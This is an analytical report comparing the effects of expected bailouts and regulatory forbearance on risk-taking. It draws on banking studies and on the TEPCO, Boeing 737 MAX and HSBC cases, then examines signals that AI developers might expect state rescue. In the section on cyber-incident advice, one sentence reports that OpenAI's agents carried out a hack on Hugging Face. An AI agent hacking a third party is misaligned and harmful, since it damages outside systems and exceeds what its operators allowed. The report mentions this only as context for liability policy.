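The standard example of forbearance is the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Thrifts had lent for decades at fixed rates. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, they had to pay depositors more than they earned on old mortgages, and many became insolvent at the market value of those mortgages. Regulators lowered the minimum capital requirement from 5% to 3% and let thrifts count doubtful items as capital. Many insolvent thrifts, which the economist Edward Kane called zombie thrifts, therefore stayed open, and new laws let them enter riskier businesses.

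The thrift crisis shows how expensive regulatory leniency can be, but researchers cannot tell from it how much of the damage leniency caused, because deposit insurance protected the thrifts' creditors throughout and deregulation gave their owners new ways to gamble at the same time.

In 1983, the regional office that supervised thrifts in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and many of its supervisors did not move with it. The economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that thrifts in the region then took more risk than thrifts elsewhere. All of them had the same federal deposit insurance, so a difference in expected bailouts is unlikely to explain the result. But Texas also had an oil and property boom and bust, which complicates any comparison with other regions. The thrifts may also have taken more risk because they expected nobody to notice, rather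 than because they expected a regulator to notice and do nothing.

Sumit Agarwal and his co-authors compared lenient and strict supervisors of the same banks. State and federal examiners alternate at many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule, so a bank cannot choose the more lenient one. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Under federal examination, banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital. States with especially lenient examiners had more bank failures, although those states may have differed in other ways.

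Because examiners rotate, this study isolates the effect of strictness better than any other here. But it mostly measures how strictness changes what a bank reports and how much capital it holds while the examiner is there. A bank that knows a strict examiner will come next year has little chance to take advantage of a lenient one this year, so the study may understate the effect of permanent leniency.

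A bank can sometimes predict leniency from the condition of other banks. Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç studied large banks in 21 emerging economies in the 1990s and found that governments were less likely to close or take over a failing bank when the rest of the banking system was weak. This fits the theory of banks that fail together. It shows that banks could exploit how regulators behave, but not that they took more risk because they expected leniency.

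The 1991 law that forces American regulators to act early created a system called prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five categories by their capital. A bank below the minimum must submit a plan to restore its capital and accept limits on its growth. If its equity falls to 2% of its assets or less, regulators must put it under outside control within 90 days unless they can justify another course.

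The rule removes some of regulators' discretion over how to respond to a given capital level, but they still influence the level a bank reports. Reported capital falls only when the bank recognises its losses. Agarwal and his co-authors found that banks admit to more bad loans under strict examiners, which suggests that a lenient examiner can delay the trigger without openly breaking the rule.

In *Kicking the Can Down the Road*, Acharya, Steffen and colleagues (2020) studied how banks behaved after governments let them keep operating in poor condition. In the 2008–2009 crisis, each euro-area government had to rescue its own banks. Governments with weak public finances tended to give guarantees, which cost almost nothing at first, and to delay putting in capital. A bank was about 30% more likely to receive capital for each extra percentage point of national income that its government collected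 in revenue.

Some banks were therefore short of capital because their government could not afford to help, and others because it chose not to. Acharya and colleagues wanted to concentrate on the second group, so they gave more weight to banks that had received more forbearance. For example, they would treat a German bank left without capital as having received more forbearance than an equally weak Irish one, because Germany had more money.

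Between 2009 and 2012, the undercapitalised banks lost more of their equity and reduced their lending. Their loans fell by one percentage point of total assets, while loans at stronger banks rose by two. The undercapitalised banks' securities holdings rose by 5.5 points, compared with a quarter of a point at stronger banks. They bought government bonds especially in 2011 and 2012, when several countries looked likely to default. They also lent more to "zombie" firms, weak companies that paid less interest than highly rated ones in the same industry. Among borrowers that the rules treated as equally risky, the banks looked for those that would pay the most.

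That is much closer to gambling than what Ben-David and colleagues found in America. One possible reason is that American regulators pushed distressed banks harder, but the two banking systems differ in many other ways. The European results on individual loans also disappear without the weighting. Acharya and colleagues take this as a sign that forbearance made the incentives worse. It could equally mean that the results depend on a judgment about which governments could have done more.

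The study is also hard to use in a comparison with bailouts, because forbearance here largely means that a government did not put in money. Nobody ordered the stronger banks to stop doing something dangerous. The study therefore measures the lack of one kind of bailout at banks that often had another kind, a guarantee.

### Rescue and restraint in the same banks

The German records allow a more direct test because they cover both rescues and interventions by the federal supervisor, BaFin. Rescue money came mainly from the associations' funds, while BaFin could warn a bank, restrict its business, act against its managers or fine it. Dam and Koetter asked whether a high chance of rescue was less harmful at banks where BaFin had intervened.

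| Type of intervention | Examples | Cases | Did it weaken the effect of an expected rescue on distress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Hearings, official disapproval, threats of further measures | 925 | No |
| Restrictions | Bans on new loans, new deposits or dividends | 240 | No |
| Action against management | Rejecting appointments, limiting managers' powers, installing a supervisory officer | 35 | Yes |
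| Penalties | Fines for the bank or its managers | 10 | Yes, but less clearly |

Dam and Koetter found that action against managers lowered a bank's probability of distress by 0.62 percentage points and that penalties lowered it by 0.45 points, compared with an average probability of 8%. They concluded that supervisors can curb the moral hazard that bailouts create, provided they use stern measures. This result is useful for a government that cannot credibly refuse a rescue, because it suggests that the government can still limit the damage through supervision.

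The evidence for this is weak. The sample has more than 30,000 yearly observations but only 35 actions against management and 10 penalties. The effect of acting against managers disappears when risk is measured in five other ways. The evidence for penalties is stronger, because banks that paid them had fewer bad loans and more capital than would otherwise be expected from their chance of rescue. But Dam and Koetter also count a fall in fixed-rate assets in favour of penalties, and elsewhere in the paper they interpret such a fall as a sign of greater risk.

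The result for warnings also calls for caution, because successful warnings are hard to detect. A bank that improves after a warning looks like any other sound bank in the data. Dam and Koetter acknowledge this, and in their tests with other measures, warnings reduced moral hazard in capital ratios and in one kind of interest-rate risk.

Of the measures in the table, restrictions are the most similar to halting a training run or blocking a release, and they made no difference. This is weak evidence that restraint would fail to discipline AI developers, because BaFin imposed 202 of the 240 restrictions on banks that received capital or disappeared in a merger, and by then their owners had little left to protect. The restrictions that matter for a developer would follow a warning incident at a company that still had a great deal to lose, and the German data contain few such cases.

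The table also does not show why acting against managers might work better than restricting the bank. A plausible explanation is that managers decide how much risk to take, and they may keep their jobs if fellow banks inject capital, but a rescue does not restore authority they have lost. If so, threatening to remove a developer's executives after a warning incident could discourage risk-taking more than temporarily banning one of its products.

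Berger, Bouwman and colleagues (2016), in *Bank liquidity creation following regulatory interventions and capital support*, came closest to putting both kinds of state action on one scale. They studied 2,501 German banks from 1999 to 2009. Supervisors intervened in 278 banks, and 114 received capital. Both groups contain many weak banks, so Berger and colleagues needed influences on the authorities that did not otherwise affect a bank's behaviour. They used three:

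- *Votes for pro-business parties in state elections.* Politicians nominate the heads of the supervisory bodies, and a larger vote for these parties went with more interventions.
- *Distance from the bank to its insurance fund.* Banks far from their fund were less likely to receive capital and more likely to face an intervention, perhaps because the fund found it harder to watch them.
- *The presence of a healthy bank that could buy the troubled one.* Where the law allowed such a purchase, the authorities had less need to do anything else.

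Banks became safer after both intervention and capital support. Risk-weighted assets, which count each asset according to how risky regulators consider it, fell as a share of total assets by 15 percentage points after an intervention and by 10.5 points after capital support. Capital support did more than intervention to increase the loss a bank could absorb before becoming insolvent. The changes are surprisingly large for a single year, so their direction is probably more reliable than their size.

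Capital support also reduced lending by 15.2 percentage points of total assets, while interventions had no significant effect on lending. Interventions did reduce liquidity creation, by 9.8 percentage points from an average of 22.3% of assets, and capital support left it unchanged overall. Banks create liquidity when they fund long-term loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at once. Severe interventions had more than twice the effect of moderate ones and, as in the earlier study, interventions aimed at management had a larger effect than those aimed at the bank's business.

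The finding that rescued banks became safer is compatible with Dam and Koetter's finding that the prospect of rescue made banks riskier, because the two concern different moments. A bank that expects help can take more risk beforehand, then take less once the help has arrived, because its owners have more to lose and its rescuers are watching. Berger and colleagues suggest that the source of the money may explain why their results differ from some American results, since most of the German support came from other banks, while TARP used taxpayers' money.

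The German studies also define support differently. Dam and Koetter recorded 1,171 capital injections between 1999 and 2006 alone. Even if each of the 114 banks in the later study had received capital in all eight years, the total would be only 912. The studies' results are therefore less comparable than their common source suggests.

### No common scale

None of these studies compares the effects of expecting a bailout and expecting forbearance. Dam and Koetter estimated how banks respond to an expected rescue, but looked only at interventions that had happened. Berger and colleagues measured both protection and restraint, but only after they had occurred. Kim estimated beliefs about bailouts but did not include a regulator who might show forbearance.

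A proper comparison would need a second estimate for each bank, of how likely the supervisor was to act if the bank became reckless. The German data might provide one, since Berger and colleagues already used votes and distances to predict interventions. Researchers could then test whether ten points more expected leniency adds more or less than 0.7 points of distress. Until then, the banking evidence supports the claim that each expectation does harm. The better measurements for bailouts reflect what economists have been able to count and don't show that bailouts do more harm.

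Even a good comparison would be hard to apply to AI. Every bank has to calculate its capital ratios, and although these are imperfect and often late, legislators can use them to set in advance when a regulator must act. No comparable number measures how dangerous an AI developer's work is. An AI regulator could therefore be lenient by deciding that an incident was not serious, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

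The German banks could also learn from how their own region had treated other distressed banks. Dam and Koetter had 2,443 yearly observations of such banks. Frontier developers have almost no precedents of their own, so they have to infer the state's intentions from official statements, contracts and the treatment of other industries. One conspicuous decision could therefore change their expectations far more than one more rescue would change a German bank's.

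Most of the banks behind Dam and Koetter's result were small cooperatives owned by their depositors. Dam and Koetter found no significant effect of expected rescue among shareholder-owned banks, the form closest to a frontier developer. They warn against reading much into this, because such banks made up only 4% of the sample.

The largest difference from the AI case is that these studies measure only danger to the bank's own finances, using indicators that range from bad loans to the probability of distress. A solvent developer would look safe on all of these measures even if it were dangerous to others.

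## Case histories from nuclear power, aviation and banking

The bank studies leave out harm to outsiders, but inquiries into disasters and scandals document it. Some occurred at firms the state could hardly do without, such as Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), Boeing and HSBC. The inquiries into all three criticised the authorities as well as the company. Among American nuclear operators and airline pilots, by contrast, some form of protection went together with better safety.

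### TEPCO and the tsunami

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high struck TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which the company had prepared for waves of about six metres. The cooling systems lost power, and three reactor cores melted. TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008, from a government assessment of offshore earthquakes, that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there. Managers asked an engineering society to study the method further and built no new defences. They gave the regulator the figure four days before the disaster.

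TEPCO had reason to expect leniency. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, appointed by Japan's parliament, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and wrote that resisting regulatory pressure and covering up small accidents had become accepted practice in the industry. A ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) quotes the parliamentary commission's finding that TEPCO worked very closely with the regulators and strongly influenced them.

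But the leniency had limits. In 2002 the public learned that TEPCO had falsified inspection records for years. The government ordered one Fukushima reactor to close for a year, and by the following April all 17 of the company's reactors were idle. TEPCO therefore knew that the authorities could shut down its reactors, and this may have made it afraid to disclose problems. A former manager told prosecutors that the company put off the tsunami defences partly because officials might demand a shutdown until the work was finished. Executives disputed his account at their trial. If he was right, the threat of a shutdown encouraged TEPCO to conceal problems as well as to take care.

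TEPCO could also expect financial help. Japanese law had made nuclear operators liable without limit since 1961, but it provided for state aid if damages exceeded their insurance. After the accident the government set up a fund to help TEPCO pay compensation, and in 2012 it put ¥1 trillion of capital into the company in return for just over half of the votes. Bondholders were repaid in full, while shareholders kept shares that had lost about 90% of their value, so the rescue protected lenders much better than owners. The government's estimate of the total cost, including dismantling the plant, later passed ¥23 trillion, several times what the company had been worth.

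Probably no one at TEPCO was counting on this rescue. The government's inquiry, the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations (2012), found in the *Executive Summary of the Final Report* that operators and officials shared a "myth of safety", the belief that a severe accident could never happen at a Japanese plant. A manager who believes that has no reason to think about a bailout, but still has to deal with an order to build a wall. Regulatory leniency could therefore have weakened TEPCO's precautions even if nobody there thought about who would pay for a meltdown.

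However, the government committee also described causes that had little to do with favouritism. Earthquakes were the only natural hazard with an established method for calculating the probability of an accident, and regulators and operators were busy rechecking plants against earthquake standards. NISA was short of staff, and no one asked Japan's disaster council to review its plans for a nuclear accident combined with a natural disaster until three days before the tsunami. TEPCO was also short of money, because an earthquake in 2007 had closed its largest plant and pushed it into its first annual loss in decades. NISA's failure was forbearance only to the extent that it understood the danger, because a regulator that shares the industry's mistaken belief that a plant is safe will let it run without thinking that this is lenient.

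Regulation did not become lenient again under state ownership. From 2021 to 2023 a new and more independent regulator barred TEPCO from operating that same large plant because of security failings, although the government was the majority owner and needed the plant's income to recover its money. This is a counterexample to the worry that a state shareholding discourages regulators from restraining a company, though Japan created the new regulator only after a disaster.

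### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software relying on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing employees. A 2020 congressional inquiry blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did such delegated work reported signs of undue pressure.

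The FAA had reason to act after the first crash, because its own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. China was then the first country to ground the MAX, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*, and the FAA followed two days later. A grounding in November 2018 would have saved the 157 people who died in the second crash. The FAA may have made an honest mistake rather than done Boeing a favour, since 15 crashes over several decades would be rare events and it trusted pilots to cope in the meantime.

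Boeing's expectations are harder to establish. The company later admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided how much training MAX pilots needed. If the FAA had required simulator training, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX the airline bought. People who are sure of leniency have little reason to deceive a regulator, so the deception suggests that some Boeing staff feared a costly training rule. They may still have been confident that nobody would ground the aircraft. Boeing was also hurrying to match a new, more efficient Airbus, and that pressure would have existed under any regulator.

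The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, so any expectation of complete leniency turned out to be wrong. During the pandemic in 2020, Boeing asked for $60 billion of public support for the aerospace industry, and Congress set aside $17 billion in loans for businesses critical to national security. Boeing turned the loans down after the Treasury made clear that it would want a stake in return. Instead it sold $25 billion of bonds, shortly after the Federal Reserve calmed the market by promising to buy corporate debt. Some of the buyers may have assumed that the government would never let Boeing default, but the sale alone is not enough to tell whether they did.

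The criminal case against Boeing ended without a conviction. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the government, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing reformed and paid $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines and victims' families. Two days before that period ended, a door plug panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company offered to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In May 2025 the department settled again, for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. The judge dismissed the case that November, although he doubted that the settlement served the public interest.

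A conviction could have put Boeing's military contracts at risk, so the settlements removed a possible restraint on the company as well as sparing it a trial. The grounding cost Boeing about eight times as much as the 2021 agreement. Even after that $20 billion loss, Boeing's factory failed to refit four bolts, and the door plug blew out. Boeing had lost many experienced workers during the pandemic by then, so it is hard to tell whether the grounding had any lasting effect on care.

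The FAA responded to the blowout with a milder restraint, capping production at 38 MAX aircraft a month in 2024 and raising the cap to 42 in October 2025 after inspecting the production lines. Fortune (2025) reported that output in 2024 had fallen well below the limit. In May 2026, according to AviationPros, Boeing completed the FAA's review for 47 a month. Centre for Aviation's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026) reports that Boeing was still struggling to sustain that rate in October 2026 and put off its target for steady production to 2027. It hopes to reach 52 a month in the second half of that year. The obstacles Boeing named were mostly its own supply of wings and fuselages and a new assembly line. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that the new line still faced an FAA audit before its first deliveries in late November.

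A regulator can threaten a cap like this more credibly than a grounding, because airlines still receive aircraft and the regulator can tighten or loosen the cap in steps. An AI regulator could similarly limit how many customers may use a model, or how large the next training run may be. But we cannot tell from this cap how well such limits encourage care, because for long periods Boeing could not have built more aircraft anyway.

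The FAA has also taken back some of the work it used to delegate. When it approved the smallest MAX in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas. That same year, its administrator told Reuters it was "important for the country that Boeing is successful" (Miami Herald, 2026). An official can believe that and still enforce the rules, but Boeing has good reason to find the remark encouraging.

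### HSBC and the threat to its charter

The HSBC case involved money laundering rather than a fatal accident, but it matters here because internal records show officials discussing whether punishing the bank would do too much damage. *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, draws on Treasury emails the staff obtained and also describes the misconduct. From 2006 to 2009, HSBC's American bank gave Mexico its lowest risk rating and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico. Traffickers laundered at least $881 million in drug money through the American bank. Staff elsewhere in the group removed the names of sanctioned countries from payment messages so that American banks would not block the payments.

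By September 2012, the Justice Department's money-laundering section wanted HSBC to plead guilty. Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, then warned the chairman of the Federal Reserve that prosecuting a bank like HSBC could lead to financial contagion. On a conference call the next day, the American bank regulator explained that a guilty plea would force it to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking HSBC's charter. British regulators replied that even the threat of revocation could cause a global financial disaster. In November, the Justice Department offered HSBC an agreement to defer prosecution for five years. The bank admitted the violations and paid about $1.92 billion, which one analyst estimated was five weeks of its income. Its share price rose on the day of the announcement.

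The Justice Department's decision not to prosecute HSBC was strictly a prosecutorial one, but it worked like regulatory forbearance because officials feared the restrictions that a conviction might bring. No bailout was involved. HSBC was solvent and had come through the financial crisis by raising money from its own shareholders instead of taking state capital. Its size helped to protect it even though it didn't need a rescue.

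The officials also acted on a fear that nobody had quantified. David Cohen, a senior Treasury official, later testified that the Justice Department had asked about the likely effect on the financial system, and that the Treasury could not give a meaningful assessment. HSBC's regulators could therefore warn of the danger without having to defend an estimate. A government trying to discipline an AI developer might hear similar warnings that hospitals, banks or the armed forces would lose a service they depend on, and would probably find them just as hard to check.

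The severity of the possible sanction made leniency more likely. Prosecutors chose an agreement that left HSBC's licence alone over a conviction that would have put its entire American business in doubt. A threat to remove particular executives would have been much less dangerous to the financial system. *Too big to fail, too big to jail*, an article on the case, points out that institutions, not individuals, pose systemic risk, yet no HSBC employee stood trial.

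New York State's financial regulator limited the leniency somewhat. In August 2012 it had reached its own settlement with another British bank, Standard Chartered, over transactions with Iran. The federal agencies then hurried to finish with HSBC before New York could act, at what one Treasury official called "alarming speed". The haste led to mistakes, and the Republican staff criticize it, but it also suggests that a firm has less reason to count on forbearance when more than one authority can act against it.

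HSBC softened an agreement even though Holder had offered it on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Under the first version, executives who failed the bank's compliance standards would lose their entire bonus for the year, but the final version covered only senior executives and did not make the loss automatic.

These findings come from a report by one party's staff. The full committee never adopted it, although Gulf News' *Some banks are too big even for US Justice Department* notes that no other member dissented. The emails record what Treasury officials heard from prosecutors, but the prosecutors' own files remain closed. In March 2013 Holder told senators that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute, but in May he told the House that banks were not too big to jail.

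The emails were also written years after the misconduct, so they are not evidence that HSBC expected leniency while it was breaking the law. In 2003 its head of compliance acknowledged that altering payment messages could give the authorities a basis for action, but the bank let its affiliates continue for three more years. Perhaps managers thought they would not be caught, or that the fine would be smaller than the profit. The 2012 decision probably matters more for its effect on other banks' expectations than as evidence of HSBC's.

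### American reactors after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, so the accident was an almost ideal warning. The Price-Anderson Act already capped the damages American nuclear operators could owe, and it still does. Under a change Congress made in 1975, if damages exceed the responsible plant's insurance, every other operator must contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor. The total available today is roughly $16 billion. Because operators share this liability, each has a financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants.

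The same operators answered to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a reactor by suspending or revoking its licence. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC kept the plant's undamaged reactor shut for more than six years. Every other owner could see what a similar shutdown would do to its own business.

The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979 to police themselves. Its inspection teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, grade each plant. INPO reveals the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face his peers. The operators also set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which requires its members to belong to INPO and bases its premiums partly on INPO's grades. Careless operators therefore pay more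 than careful ones, which was not the case under the old federal indemnity fee.

Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, did not make adequate changes until the NRC ordered the plant closed in March 1987. The NRC had learned that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the top executives soon left. The plant stayed shut for about two years.

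American reactors did become more reliable. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by around 2000. INPO contributed to this, but so did stricter NRC rules, better equipment and electricity markets that rewarded plants for running without interruption. But these figures measure ordinary disruptions, which operators have a commercial reason to prevent, so they are weaker evidence about the chance of a meltdown.

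American regulators were not always firm either. In 2001 the NRC suspected that reactors like the one at Davis-Besse in Ohio might have cracks near the top of the reactor vessel, and its staff drafted an order to shut that plant for inspection by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until February. Inspectors then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the decision was strongly influenced by the agency's wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. INPO had not prevented the problem either.

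Trout wants frontier AI to have an insurer like NEIL, one that specialises in covering a few major developers for catastrophes and is preferably owned by them. He argues that insurers can pay for safety research that benefits a whole industry if they cover enough of it to recover the cost. But most nuclear operators in the 1980s were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. AI developers would have to open their work to direct rivals. A mutual insurer would also need an authority like the NRC behind it, because otherwise a developer that disliked its grade could pay the higher premium and carry on.

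### Leniency for pilots who report mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned the other airlines. The FAA responded by encouraging pilots to report errors and promising leniency, but many did not trust the agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 the FAA asked NASA to run the programme, known as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

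Pilots, controllers and mechanics have sent NASA well over a million reports, which it uses to warn the industry about confusing procedures and faulty equipment. NASA removes names from the reports before anyone else uses them. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first in five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

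This protection is much narrower than the forbearance that Boeing enjoyed after the first MAX crash. It spares a person from punishment but doesn't stop the authorities from correcting the danger, and it excludes deliberate violations. A similar promise to an AI developer's employees could lead them to report incidents that the company might otherwise hide. But a promise never to halt a model if the company reported its faults would let the company continue the dangerous activity with the authority's full knowledge. A reporting system can also fail easily without a trusted go-between. When an engineer who had inspected TEPCO's reactors told the government about the falsified records in 2000, officials gave the company his name.

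Nobody knows exactly how many accidents the American reporting system has prevented. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports does not reliably show how dangerous flying is. Airlines also improved their aircraft, training and radar during the same decades. The main evidence for the system is the specific hazards that people corrected after reading the reports.

### What such cases can show

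Investigators study Fukushima and the MAX because they were disasters, but do not hold inquiries into indispensable firms that had lenient regulators for decades and harmed nobody. Suppose that 100 indispensable firms have lenient regulators and three of them cause disasters. The histories of those three cannot show how many of the disasters strict regulation would have prevented. A researcher would also need to know how often comparable firms cause disasters under strict regulators.

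Comparing Japanese and American nuclear power partly separates the effects of expected bailout and expected forbearance. Operators in both countries had reason to expect financial protection, but Japanese operators faced harsher liability on paper, because the law did not limit what they owed. If fear of damages mattered most, Japanese plants should have been more careful. The two countries differed more clearly in supervision. American operators answered to an agency that was separate from the industry's promoters and did close plants, and their peers graded them. But few American reactors face tsunamis like the one at Fukushima, and the Davis-Besse incident might have turned out much worse. The comparison suggests that supervision matters more than liability, but it is far from proof.

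It is even harder to establish what the companies expected. An inquiry can show that a regulator was lenient, but that doesn't prove the company relied on leniency. Employees at TEPCO, Boeing and HSBC all concealed information, which they would have had less reason to do if they had felt safe. They may have feared small interventions, such as a training rule or a repair order, while feeling sure that the state would never close the business. The records fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that managers under pressure to cut costs hoped nobody would notice.

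Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises, is only partly a rival explanation, because a company that has captured its regulator normally knows it and so expects leniency. A regulator's ignorance is a separate explanation. If NISA did not understand the tsunami risk, or the FAA did not understand the MAX software, a stricter attitude alone would have achieved little. Both agencies would also have needed engineers able to question what the companies told them.

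The histories are even less informative about expected bailouts. TEPCO received one after the harm, Boeing turned one down and HSBC did not need one. The cases show that firms can cause severe harm when no rescue is in prospect, but an expected rescue could still have made credit cheaper for all three, and no inquiry looked for that effect. Investigators asked who had known about a danger and who could have stopped it, and they had little reason to ask why lenders had not been more cautious.

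## Signs that AI developers can expect financial rescue

No frontier AI developer has needed rescuing yet, but since November 2025 companies, officials and investors have argued in public about whether the state would step in. These statements are only indirect evidence of what they believe. A company may ask for help it does not expect to get, and an official may rule out a rescue and later be unable to refuse one. Credit prices are better evidence, because lenders lose money when they guess wrong, but they mostly concern firms that supply developers with computing power.

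### What OpenAI asked for

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private equity and perhaps the government would help finance its chips. She spoke of a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would lower the interest rate and let OpenAI borrow a larger share of the cost. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure and that the word had muddied her point. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that it should be allowed to fail if it got things wrong. By then OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, while its annual revenue was about $20 billion, so its lenders had good reason to want a guarantor.

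OpenAI had also sent the White House a letter on 27 October asking the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, server makers and suppliers of grid equipment. The letter also recommended grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers. Altman said the company had discussed guarantees only for chip factories. His denial, read literally, is consistent with the letter, because the loans would have gone to OpenAI's suppliers. But OpenAI would have gained from cheaper equipment, and the tax credit would have covered data centres directly.

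Another of Altman's remarks that autumn has more to do with safety than with paying for expansion. He told the economist Tyler Cowen in a podcast interview that the government would end up as AI's insurer of last resort. He later explained that he had meant a catastrophe only a government could deal with, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that he did not want the government to write insurance policies for AI companies. This is close to what Trout calls charity hazard, since OpenAI pays no premium for the emergency response Altman expects. But he did not say that the state should also pay the damages OpenAI might owe.

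### What officials promised

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded to Friar's remark the next day. He wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI because the United States had at least five major developers and others would take the place of one that failed. This reason makes his promise more believable than a pledge without one, because it would still apply if a developer failed.

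In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar promise about damages. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that he urged a House committee not to give developers "a blank check on liability" and said that making them liable was the best way to guarantee safety. He also claimed that developers were asking for an exemption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something narrower, a waiver covering certain safety discussions between companies, though OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms caused by AI.

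A month later Bessent dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed systemic economic risks, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*. An official who sees no such risk has no reason to plan a rescue, but he also has little reason to plan how a large developer could fail in an orderly way. Without such a plan, a rescue may be the only option in a crisis.

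A bailout has opponents on both the left and the right. Senator Bernie Sanders said that taxpayers would never bail out the industry, according to Common Dreams (2026), and the conservative columnist Daniel Horowitz wrote that lenders and investors should absorb the losses. A large rescue would probably need money from Congress, so this opposition could make one harder to pass. But in 2008 the House of Representatives voted down the bank rescue, share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised bill four days later.

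### The advice on cyber incidents

On 12 November 2026, seven weeks after Bessent's testimony, the White House's AI task force advised federal agencies to ease their policies on liability for cyber incidents. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call this a protection against damages from hacks like the one OpenAI's agents carried out in July on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. News reports describe a narrower measure. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed official, that the aim was to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) summarises a think tank's account that the task force wanted at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in good faith.

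Neither account mentions lawsuits by victims. If the accounts are right, the advice concerns penalties that agencies impose, so it is closer to forbearance than to a bailout. It may even improve safety, as NASA's reporting system for pilots probably does, provided agencies can still make a company fix the fault it reports.

Some in Congress want to move the other way. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. A developer therefore has little basis for predicting who would pay for its next serious incident.

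### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

The clearest case of the government acting to prop up the AI industry involves Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in November 2026 over a relationship that raised national-security questions, and the company lost about $1 trillion in market value while he was away. The board turned down his offer to return, then reinstated him on 23 November. Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that President Trump had publicly called for his reinstatement and that Vice President Vance had argued for it to the board. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said. Nvidia's shares rose by more than 31% that day.

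Ten days later, while Huang was testifying to the Senate, Trump wrote that he did not want to preside over "a Financial Collapse", according to The American Conservative's *Trump's Big Bet on Jensen Huang*. Former labour secretary Robert Reich said that Nvidia had officially been deemed too big to fail.

That overstates what happened, because Nvidia was very profitable and in no danger of failing, and the intervention cost taxpayers nothing. The intervention is good evidence that this president will use his influence to support AI share prices, but much weaker evidence that the government would pay a developer's debts, which could run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

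The episode may matter more for what executives expect. A carefully designed bailout removes the managers whose decisions made it necessary, but this intervention restored one. Other chief executives could conclude that the president would protect them too if investors considered them irreplaceable. However, Huang's trouble had nothing to do with testing AI models. An executive whose product had just caused a disaster would be much harder to defend.

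### What lenders charge

Investors can insure a company's debt with a credit default swap. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller pays out if the company defaults. *KI-Schulden* (2026), from a German investment site, gives the premiums for four companies in late November 2026. The table's last column converts each premium into a chance of default, assuming that lenders recover 40% of their money and expect no rescue.

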